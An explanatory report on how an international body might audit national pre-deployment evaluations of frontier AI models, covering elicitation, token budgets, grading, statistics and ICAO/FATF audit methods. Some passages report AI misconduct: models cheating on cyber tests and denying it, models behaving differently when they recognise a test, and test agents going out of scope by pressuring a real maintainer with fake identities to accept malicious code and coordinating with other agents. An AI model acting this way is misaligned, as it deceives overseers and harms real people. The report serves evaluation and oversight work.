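# Auditing the quality of national pre-deployment evaluations of frontier AI models

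## National AI testing and the proposal to audit it

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its release to find out what dangerous things it can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold. Developers run these tests on their own models, and since 2023 a handful of governments have also run them on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. A national evaluator is a government body that does this work for a country, whether or not it can also forbid a release.

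A model released in one country is usually available online in most others immediately, so most governments depend on tests run by others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a world body that would certify countries and leave the inspection of firms and models to national authorities. This international auditor would need to know whether a country's testers are competent and whether they report their verdicts honestly. National evaluators already test developers' models, but no international body is known to audit those evaluators today.

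### From access to release

An evaluation starts with the evaluator and the developer negotiating access. At the most basic level, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as any customer could. Trager and colleagues note that some evaluations need far more access, up to the model's internal parameters and the environments in which the developer trained it. Evaluators may also want a copy with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to answer questions about them. The two sides also agree on a timetable, which is often a matter of weeks.

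Next the evaluator picks its tasks, such as fifty break-ins on a simulated company network, and sets in advance the score above which it would call the model dangerous. It connects the model to tools such as a command line, sets a computing budget for each attempt, and adjusts prompts and settings until the model performs about as well as it can. This adjustment is called elicitation. If the evaluator does too little of it, it will find less capability than the model has, which is called under-elicitation.

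Evaluators then run the tests. Software keeps an evaluation log, the full record of inputs, outputs, actions, settings and scores, and somebody has to read a good part of it. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the testing of AI agents, explained why to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), using the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through will miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Scores can also mislead because a model cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's evaluator tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A score obtained by cheating doesn't measure a model's hacking skill, and evaluators can't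 tell from the score alone whether the model cheated.

Finally, the evaluator writes up what it found, and someone decides whether to release the model. In autumn 2024, for example, Anthropic gave British and American government institutes early access to an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a joint test. The institutes tested its skills in biology, hacking and software development. The American institute also tested the model's built-in safeguards and got around them in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their report in November. The release decision was Anthropic's, and neither institute had the power to stop it.

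Governments also do the smaller part of the testing. Much of it still happens inside the developers, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) describes, and the companies' methods are still changing. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. A national evaluator with a few weeks and a small team will be tempted to rely on the developer's results, and an auditor would want to know how much it did.

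### Who tests, and with what power

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. It tests models with developers' permission. No statute gives it a right of access, and it cannot block a release.

The American counterpart is on its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up in the Commerce Department under President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose job was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security (Capacity Media, *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards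 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's order of 29 September that the executive branch write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

The change in mandate matters more than the names. In 2025 Lutnick also directed the centre to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). So the same office judges whether American models are dangerous and defends them against foreign rules. These two jobs can conflict, and a foreign auditor would deal with the office in both roles.

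In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The summary also quotes the clause ruling out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

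Around the same time, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026). The centre continued to evaluate models internally. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework by the start of August and has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore learn about particular reviews mostly from what companies choose to mention. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his firm had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".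 In June, a House panel advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, as described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent head. Critics fear that findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Nobody has identified a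 finding that was altered, and it is hard to see how an outsider could now that publication has stopped.

The European Commission has legal power over developers, but they don't need its approval before launching a model, and it may never test a given model. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" (the Act presumes this above 10^25 operations of training compute) must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if these don't settle the matter, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever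 is higher.

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. Providers do much of the testing themselves and regulators review it. The assessment mainly checks content for politically forbidden speech, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A service could pass without anyone having measured how well the underlying model writes attack software. An auditor comparing China's results with Britain's would have to account for the two countries mostly testing for different things.

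### A network without certificates

Several of these bodies already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network dates from 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US; China is not a member.

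NAAIMES works on evaluation methods. At its 2026 meeting in Seoul, members showed one another their evaluation tools and debated open problems in testing AI agents, and the network completed its first best-practice guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Individual members publish on narrower questions. The French institute advises evaluators who are short of time and money to work out first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or would leak test questions to future models.

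In AISI's account, the members agree on guidance and share what they learn, but no one examines their work or certifies them, so this is not an audit. Membership is weak evidence of an institute's quality, because an institute that tests poorly can also take part in discussions of how to test well.

### What the 2023 proposal would certify

Trager and colleagues, twelve authors from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, call their proposed auditor the International AI Organization (IAIO). Under what they call jurisdictional certification, it would certify jurisdictions and leave governments to regulate their own firms. They model it on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that audits how states oversee aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses states' defences against money laundering. The scheme excludes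 military and intelligence systems.

Participating states would use trade restrictions to create pressure to comply. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. A stricter version would certify only jurisdictions that adopt these bans. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government would have to change its own law to be lenient with a friendly country. The paper acknowledges that this version would take more political will to launch and could collapse if one key market left.

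To certify a state, the IAIO would check that it had written the international standards into law and had the "capacity to reliably enforce" its regulations. Under the proposal, this review is expected to assess outcomes, as FATF's does, as well as statutes. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack, 2023), a shorter summary, says a jurisdiction might fail either because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them.

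Under one possible set of standards, states would license large data centres, firms that train big models, and models above a computing threshold, such as 10^24 operations. Before building a model above the threshold, a firm would give its regulator details of the training procedure, data and hardware. The regulator would be able to verify that the training ran on the hardware the firm had named.

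The proposal's treatment of testing is thin compared with its technical check on hardware. The systems "would be evaluated by the firm or by third parties" to establish what risks they pose. The proposal does not specify how much elicitation is enough, who judges the quality of the third party's work, or what a regulator should do when its own result and the firm's disagree. It also leaves open whether the IAIO's auditors would see test logs or the models themselves. These omissions were reasonable in 2023. The proposal described model evaluation as an emerging field, and its first recommendation was to build consensus on minimum standards and evaluations. But an auditor working from the proposal could confirm that a country requires evaluations, that a competent authority receives them and that penalties exist, without learning anything about the quality of the evaluations.

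Assessing outcomes would help less than it seems. Air crashes are visible, and an aviation authority that does its job badly will eventually have some. For frontier AI, the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened, so a year without one could reflect either good testing or luck. Trager and colleagues cite two figures to support their approach. Accidents in civil aviation fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO began, to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous growth in traffic, and 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The fall in accidents is encouraging, although better aircraft surely account for some of it. The FATF figure measures only compliance, and they note in a footnote that trends in money laundering, and so FATF's effectiveness, are inherently hard to assess.

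The proposal also assumes that domestic regulators exist and have something to enforce. In Britain and the United States, the national evaluator has no power over release, so a certifier checking for enforcement capacity would find a testing laboratory with no regulator attached. The proposal would let small states hand the monitoring of firms to the IAIO itself, and suggests that such states might be cheaper to certify. This arrangement is sensible for a country that can't afford its own experts, but the IAIO would then be assessing its own monitoring.

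### Two ways to the same report

The gap in the proposal leaves room for paper compliance, where laws, procedures and reports meet the standard but the testing behind them is weak or lenient. This can result from incompetence or from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the industry it oversees, or the national interest in that industry, ahead of its public task. Either can lead to a lenient verdict, a conclusion more favourable to the developer than the evidence supports.

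Norland, an invented country, has a new institute that must test a frontier model on fifty simulated network break-ins. Under the rules, twenty successes would class the model as dangerous. The staff are honest and work hard. But the software that connects the model to the command line cuts off long outputs, so the model often acts without seeing the results of its last command. A limit on steps also ends each attempt long before a skilled attacker would be done. Nobody reads the logs closely because the scoring program runs without errors. The model solves six tasks, and the institute concludes and reports that it is well below the threshold.

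In Sudmark, another invented country, the testing team is excellent. Its first run, with default settings, gives a score of six out of fifty. Two weeks of elicitation raise the score to 27. The developer is the country's most valuable company, and a deputy minister suggests to the institute's director that the report be based on the "standard configuration". The director agrees. The institute files the second run in a folder marked "exploratory". Every number in the report is accurate, but the score it gives is six out of fifty, well below the threshold.

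An auditor can't tell the two reports apart by reading them. Both describe the tasks and settings, apply the threshold correctly, and carry the right signatures. But Sudmark also has a log with 27 successes and several people who remember the run, so an auditor who obtains the complete files or talks to the right engineer might discover what happened. The same checks would turn up nothing at Norland because it isn't hiding anything. Its files are complete, and its staff would pass any interview about pressure from above.

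If the auditor repeats the test with good elicitation, neither verdict holds up. This is the stronger check, but it doesn't show why the original tests went wrong, and the right response depends on the cause. Norland needs better engineers and should recheck its settings. Sudmark already had the skill, so the discovery casts doubt on every earlier verdict in which its government had a stake.

Real cases will probably be less clear-cut than these. A government that wants lenient verdicts can get them without pressuring its testers. It can keep its institute small, give it ten days per model and accept whatever access the developer offers. Sincere testers will then produce a report like Norland's for a government with Sudmark's motives. Interviews with them would reveal no pressure, because the people who wanted the low number had no part in the testing. An auditor could still detect the weak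 testing if it had a standard for what a competent team would have done with the same model.

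## What a sound evaluation must contain

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) have agreed on something close to such a standard. Their twenty-page guide, *Best Practice*, covers tests of language models in which software scores the answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives its publication date as 24 July 2026 in the announcement *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the American testing centre then called CAISI, at the standards agency NIST. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

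Both documents offer voluntary guidance to the people who run tests, but an auditor could turn most of it into questions with checkable answers. The auditor should give little weight to the agreement between the two documents, because one draws on the other. NIST writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the network's early consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts".

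### The question and the tasks

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. A team can test whether a model, working alone with standard attack tools, can take over a simulated office network, but "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. A precise question also limits what the team may claim afterwards, because a result about office networks doesn't settle whether the model could attack a power station.

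The tasks must then measure that skill. A multiple-choice exam on network security is related to hacking, but a model could pass it without being able to break into anything. NAAIMES advises evaluators to review test items manually where they can, and to document whether each test measures the skill directly or only something related to it. The guide also warns that automation distorts the choice of skills to test, because teams tend to choose those that are easy to score automatically.

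A test must also be hard enough to show the limits of a model's abilities. If every strong model gets nearly everything right, the test is saturated and can't do this. The UK's AISI reported that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved close to 100 per cent of the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking challenges, so it could put no firm upper limit on their skill. A test can also become contaminated. Questions that have been public for a while end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces that risk.

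The guide's glossary also describes preregistration, in which a team reviews and approves its planned experiments and a draft of the report before it starts work on the model. This would be one of the most useful documents for an auditor, because a team that has signed and dated its danger threshold in advance can't change it unnoticed after seeing the score.

### Drawing out what the model can do

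Elicitation works by trial and error, so a team can end up fitting its prompts and settings to the particular tasks in front of it. NAAIMES therefore advises splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, which the team studies closely to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, on which it compares prompts and settings;
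- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which it leaves unseen until the tuning is over and uses only for the reported score.

NAAIMES lists tuning and reporting results on the same tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Norland's 50 break-in tasks might be split into groups of 3, 35 and 12, but the 12 left for the final measurement are very few to base a national verdict on. The guide says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A team with only 50 good tasks would probably do better to tune on similar public ones and save most of its own for the final measurement.

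The team should also record every configuration it tried, which ones it dropped and why. It should note the model version, the company serving the model, the reasoning effort setting, and the sampling settings, which control the randomness in each answer. Even with randomness set to zero, answers can vary from run to run. The serving company matters because it may run a compressed copy of the model or limit how much text the model can take in at once, and either can lower the score. The team should record separately whether safeguards were on or off, why, and any methods it used to try to get around them. It should label each log to show whether the run was for debugging, development or the final result.

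These rules would have constrained both invented institutes. Sudmark could still have labelled its second run "exploratory", but it would have had to explain in writing why it reported a configuration that solved six tasks rather than one that solved 27. Norland would have started with small trial runs and read the transcripts of failed attempts, where the cut-off outputs were easy to see. NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. That would help Norland only if the developer had tested its model well, because if the developer had also done too little elicitation, both scores would be low and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

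### How much a bigger budget changes

The best-documented cause of under-elicitation is a small computing budget. Evaluators measure this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When an agent reaches its token limit, the software stops it and records a failure, even if the agent was halfway to a solution.

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular each gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released from November 2025 onwards made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. Both teams let their agents summarise earlier work, because a long attempt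 would otherwise overflow the model's working memory. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the summarising tool and how much from the models.

A larger study extended the test beyond hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. Each model had five attempts per task with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, and five without it. The team compared scores at the top of the usual published budget with scores at a much larger one.

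| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
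| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains for the first two benchmarks are averages with a wide spread across models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. For the two software benchmarks, the usual budget was already large, which left less room for improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The figures are compatible because the starting budgets differ, so an auditor who hears that "more budget made no difference" should ask what the starting budget was. HealthBench is a real exception, because all six models levelled off within its usual 16,000 tokens.

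McFadyen and colleagues also found that repeated attempts raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 when it wasn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack worked. A test that allows only one attempt, without feedback, could therefore understate what a persistent attacker would achieve with the model.

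A small token budget understates models' abilities most in hacking evaluations. All ten models that AISI ran on its narrow hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. AISI also estimates a "time horizon" for these challenges, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best current models, this rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI has put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, so the upper figure looks like an extrapolation, but the gap is still far too large to ignore. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, AISI reports that no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

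Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest ones first, and in hacking these tend to be the most worrying. A score that is still rising when the model reaches the limit is a lower bound on its ability. AISI now recommends reporting a curve of scores against token limits, so readers can see whether the score had levelled off before the tokens ran out.

Norland could have afforded to run its tests to AISI's 50-million-token limit, twenty times the limit it used. An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of fifty tasks would cost about $2,500. Newer models may cost more and can use over 100 million tokens, and the engineers who keep such long runs working are expensive, but the price of tokens hardly justifies Norland's lower limit.

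Most of this evidence comes from a single institute, where McFadyen and her co-authors also work. Irregular's separate tests support the finding for hacking, but in other fields evaluators have to check for themselves whether a larger budget helps.

### From answers to a score

Some tasks are easy to score because a program can check the result, such as whether the agent found a hidden password. Others need expert judgement, such as whether a plan for growing a pathogen would work. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a second language model with a written marking scheme instead.

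An automated grader can be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose a model answers 200 open questions in virology and the grader passes 80 of them. Experts re-mark 40 of the 120 failed answers and find that 10 were correct but oddly phrased. If the same share holds for the rest, about 30 of the failed answers should have passed, and the true score is nearer 55 per cent than 40. Marking another thousand questions with the same grader would not correct this bias.

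NAAIMES asks evaluators to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and measuring how often they agree. Agreement doesn't show that the grades are correct, since the graders may share a blind spot. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), warns that a grading model can be inconsistent from run to run and can have the same biases as the model it grades. It recommends fixed rules for objective criteria and language-model graders for the rest. An auditor should ask for the human-marked sample and find out who marked it and whether they already knew the automated grades, which would make the comparison much less informative.

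Even with perfect marking, a model's score depends partly on which tasks the team happened to pick. A confidence interval gives a range for this uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), uses the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, the range of success rates on similar questions that is reasonably consistent with a score of 83.

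The simplest formula takes the observed rate, p = 0.83, and the number of questions, n = 100, and works out the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.83 × 0.17/100) ≈ 0.038

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 76 to 90 per cent. That is close to the Canadian range but slightly off. ISED doesn't name its formula, but the Wilson interval reproduces its figures. With z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

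For a score of 83 out of 100, the Wilson method gives a range of 74 to 89 per cent, which is 81.8 per cent plus or minus 7.3 percentage points. The method pulls the range slightly towards 50 per cent, and it works better than the simple formula when there are few tasks or when the score is near zero or 100.

Small test sets produce very wide intervals. If a model solved five of Norland's twelve reserved tasks, the interval would run from 19 to 68 per cent. Under Norland's rule, a model is classed as dangerous at 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. The result would be consistent with a model well below or far above that threshold, so evaluators should report it as inconclusive.

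Repeating tasks helps less than people tend to assume. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks aren't 500 independent results, because an easy task is easy all five times. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, addresses this with statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation. NIST tested this approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing non-regression methods.

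A confidence interval also doesn't account for bad testing. Norland's original result, six out of fifty, has an interval of roughly 6 to 24 per cent. The whole interval is well below the threshold, but the verdict is still wrong because the formula assumes that the model had a fair chance at each task.

The written conclusion must stay within what the team tested. Norland's evidence does not support the conclusion "The model can't break into corporate networks." An accurate conclusion would be "With these tools and this step limit, the model solved six of fifty tasks, and we did not check whether a higher limit would help." That wording would have given a minister reason to ask what the model could do with a higher limit. ISED also wants reports to state their limitations and any conflict of interest. A testing body that also promotes the industry should disclose that in the report.

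### When the model games or recognises the test

A model that cheats may search for the answers online, find a solution file left on the test machine, or delete a check it keeps failing. NAAIMES advises evaluators to cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolate the test machine, use a second language model to scan transcripts for cheating, and have people check that model's findings on a sample of transcripts.

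Cheating makes a model seem more capable, which makes the verdict of a safety test stricter. But if the team counts the cheated runs as failures, the score may be too low, so the team would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

Evaluation awareness, where a model picks up cues that it is being tested and behaves differently, is harder to deal with. A model might refuse more requests or follow rules more carefully than it would in real use, so its good conduct in the test would tell the evaluator little about its conduct after release. Sometimes the model writes in its visible reasoning that the situation looks like a test. NAAIMES tells evaluators to report this alongside the results and discuss how it may have affected them. NAAIMES also acknowledges in its guide that a model may recognise a test without writing so, and that measuring this is still a research problem.

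An auditor can therefore check whether a national evaluator looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested, and whether it reported what it found. The auditor can't demand proof that the model was unaware, because nobody knows how to supply it. Awareness matters less in hacking tests than in tests of behaviour. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. Good behaviour on an honesty test is much weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

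### Keeping the test inside the test

The day after NAAIMES published its guide, agents in a British test began acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, which the institute ran to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. The institute had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

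In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, set up several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

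AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to break out of its isolated machine. The institute lists several other causes. An error in some task prompts led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The prompt identified the networks that were in scope, but OpenAI notes in its own account that the agents weren't told how they could and could not use the internet. Some agents with the right instructions also went out of bounds, so the prompt errors don't explain every case.

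An audit of quality should cover these security failures because they also damage the measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those later runs weren't independent attempts, so any success rate or confidence interval that treats them as independent is wrong. A run with a faulty prompt didn't test the skill that AISI set out to measure. Evaluation awareness is a problem here too, since AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

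Cutting off the internet completely would be safer, but the test would no longer resemble a real attack, and the score might fall for that reason alone. AISI is instead building finer controls over what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. An auditor could ask any national evaluator about these three measures. It would be a mistake to mark a country down just for reporting an incident, because AISI found and published this one itself, and an evaluator with no live monitoring and no incidents on file may just not have noticed any.

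### Where the agreed standard stops

Most of the guide's advice would have been useful to AISI that week, but strictly speaking the guide didn't apply. It leaves out tests of agents that use tools over many steps. It also leaves out:

- attacks on a model's safeguards;
- assessments in which specialists judge whether a model can work at a professional level;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user;
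- human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with, say, an internet search;
- open-world evaluations, a newer type that the guide describes only as an emerging field.

One reason for stopping there is that the other methods are newer. Another is that NAAIMES expects new evaluators to begin with automated tests. It notes that many of its practices also suit tests of agents, and for further guidance on agents it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. For uplift studies, it refers them to preliminary suggestions from the research institute RAND. Its list of exclusions names no other guidance for safeguard attacks, specialist assessments or propensity tests.

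A decision about a dangerous model is most likely to depend on tests of agents, human uplift and safeguards. Agent tests assess whether the model can carry out a cyberattack, uplift tests assess whether it would help a novice make a pathogen, and safeguard tests assess whether the public could get that help from the released version. The American institute got around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most cases, but another team might have tried for an afternoon, failed, and called them strong. The NAAIMES guide contains no agreed minimum of effort for such tests, so an auditor could not use it to fault that team.

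The guide has the same gap on computing budgets, where the evidence of under-elicitation is strongest. It mentions them briefly, says they matter more for agents, and links to AISI's findings. But it sets no minimum budget and has no rule that a score still rising when the budget runs out counts only as a lower bound. An auditor could apply such a rule anyway, and probably should, but a government that disliked the result could fairly object that it had never agreed to the rule.

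The guide also leaves out how to build new tests and how to interpret results. National evaluators rely on private tests that they wrote themselves, partly to avoid contamination, and their verdicts are interpretations. NIST's draft helps a little with the second gap, as it has a section on analysing and reporting results. Evaluators still have no common threshold above which a model counts as dangerous. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, writing about products built on models, says that no universal pass mark exists. It suggests naming a few failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, or comparing a system with an earlier version or with human performance. After meeting in December 2025, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still listed as open whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability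 they measure could lead to harm (*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

An international auditor would therefore have to write part of its own standard before it could inspect anyone. It could start with METR's protocol, NIST's draft and AISI's work on budgets, but all three come from organisations in Britain and the United States, and it would be auditing those countries' developers and evaluators. China had no part in the network's guide either, and would have good reason to question who chose the standard.

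## Reviewing laws, procedures and test records

An international auditor would probably start with documents, because they are easy to collect and a government can send them without letting anyone into its laboratory. Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed certifier on the aviation agency ICAO and the money-laundering body FATF. Both have spent years checking whether governments do what their laws require, and neither relies on documents alone.

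### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) examines the government that oversees airlines and airports, not the airlines themselves. According to ICAO's *Overview of the USOAP*, auditors assess eight "critical elements". Five concern what the state has set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with money and staff, qualification rules for its technical staff, and technical guidance. The other three concern how the state uses these to license and certify operators, keep inspecting them, and get safety problems fixed.

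The auditors work through a standard list of protocol questions. The current edition, ICAO's *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2026), has 851 questions in nine areas, each with a note on the evidence to examine. For question 8.040, the auditor reads the state's requirements to check whether it has set minimum qualifications for the staff who regulate its aerodromes. For question 8.042, the auditor compares a sample of recruitment files with those requirements to check whether the staff meet them. A country could pass 8.040 by copying its neighbour's rules, without hiring the qualified people it needs to pass 8.042 honestly.

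ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) describes how the state first answers each question itself, marking it as satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, explaining why and attaching evidence. These marks don't change the official result until ICAO has checked them. ICAO sums up its approach to evidence as "Show me", and a state with too little evidence fails the question even if it is doing the work.

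Much of this checking happens in the country. In the 2020 edition, 525 of the 790 questions required an on-site visit. Auditors also visit the industry, for example to check the protective equipment of airport firefighters. ICAO audits some states from documents alone because travel there is too dangerous or they have very little aviation. When a state reports that it has fixed a problem, ICAO may accept uploaded evidence if the problem was in the state's laws, staffing rules or guidance. For most problems with licensing, inspection or enforcement, ICAO requires a check in person or by video.

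The result is a percentage called effective implementation:

effective implementation = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100

A state can leave out questions that don't apply to it, such as those about snow if it gets none. All the others count equally, including the 212 "priority" questions in the 2020 edition, where a failure may mean that the state can't find or fix safety problems. Of the 790 questions in that edition, 392 were about what the state had set up and 398 about what it did. If all applied, a state with perfect laws and manuals that never licensed or inspected anyone would have scored almost 50 per cent. A state with poor laws and diligent inspectors could have got the same score, so the breakdown by element is more useful than the total.

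The total also depends on which questions are on the list. The global score fell by 1.53 per cent when ICAO recalculated it with the 2020 questions, although nothing had changed in any country. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* describes a focused, balanced and comprehensive set of questions as essential for measuring a state's capability. An AI auditor would have to rewrite its list much more often than ICAO does, and would struggle to compare scores from different years.

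ICAO uses a state's score and its accident rate as separate indicators when it works out the state's risk profile, and a high score isn't a forecast of few accidents. To test whether scores predict accidents, researchers would have to compare them with later accident rates and allow for traffic, wealth and the age of the aircraft. Rich countries can afford both good paperwork and new planes, so a simple correlation would be weak evidence. For frontier AI, researchers don't have a useful accident rate to compare with.

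Between visits, ICAO collects information from states and from other auditing bodies, such as the American and European aviation authorities. It calls this the "continuous monitoring approach" (CMA). If a state's account contradicts what others report, ICAO can send it a mandatory information request. A state that doesn't answer fails all the associated questions. An AI auditor would need a similar rule, or a government could avoid a bad result by sending nothing.

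### FATF's two ratings

FATF gives each country two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, assessors compare its laws and institutions with each of FATF's 40 recommendations and rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate its effectiveness in achieving each of 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low.

One recommendation, for example, is to make money laundering a crime, which the assessors can check by reading the criminal code. One of the outcomes is that the authorities investigate money laundering and that offenders are convicted and punished. To check this, the assessors need cases and conviction figures, and they visit the country to question police, prosecutors and banks.

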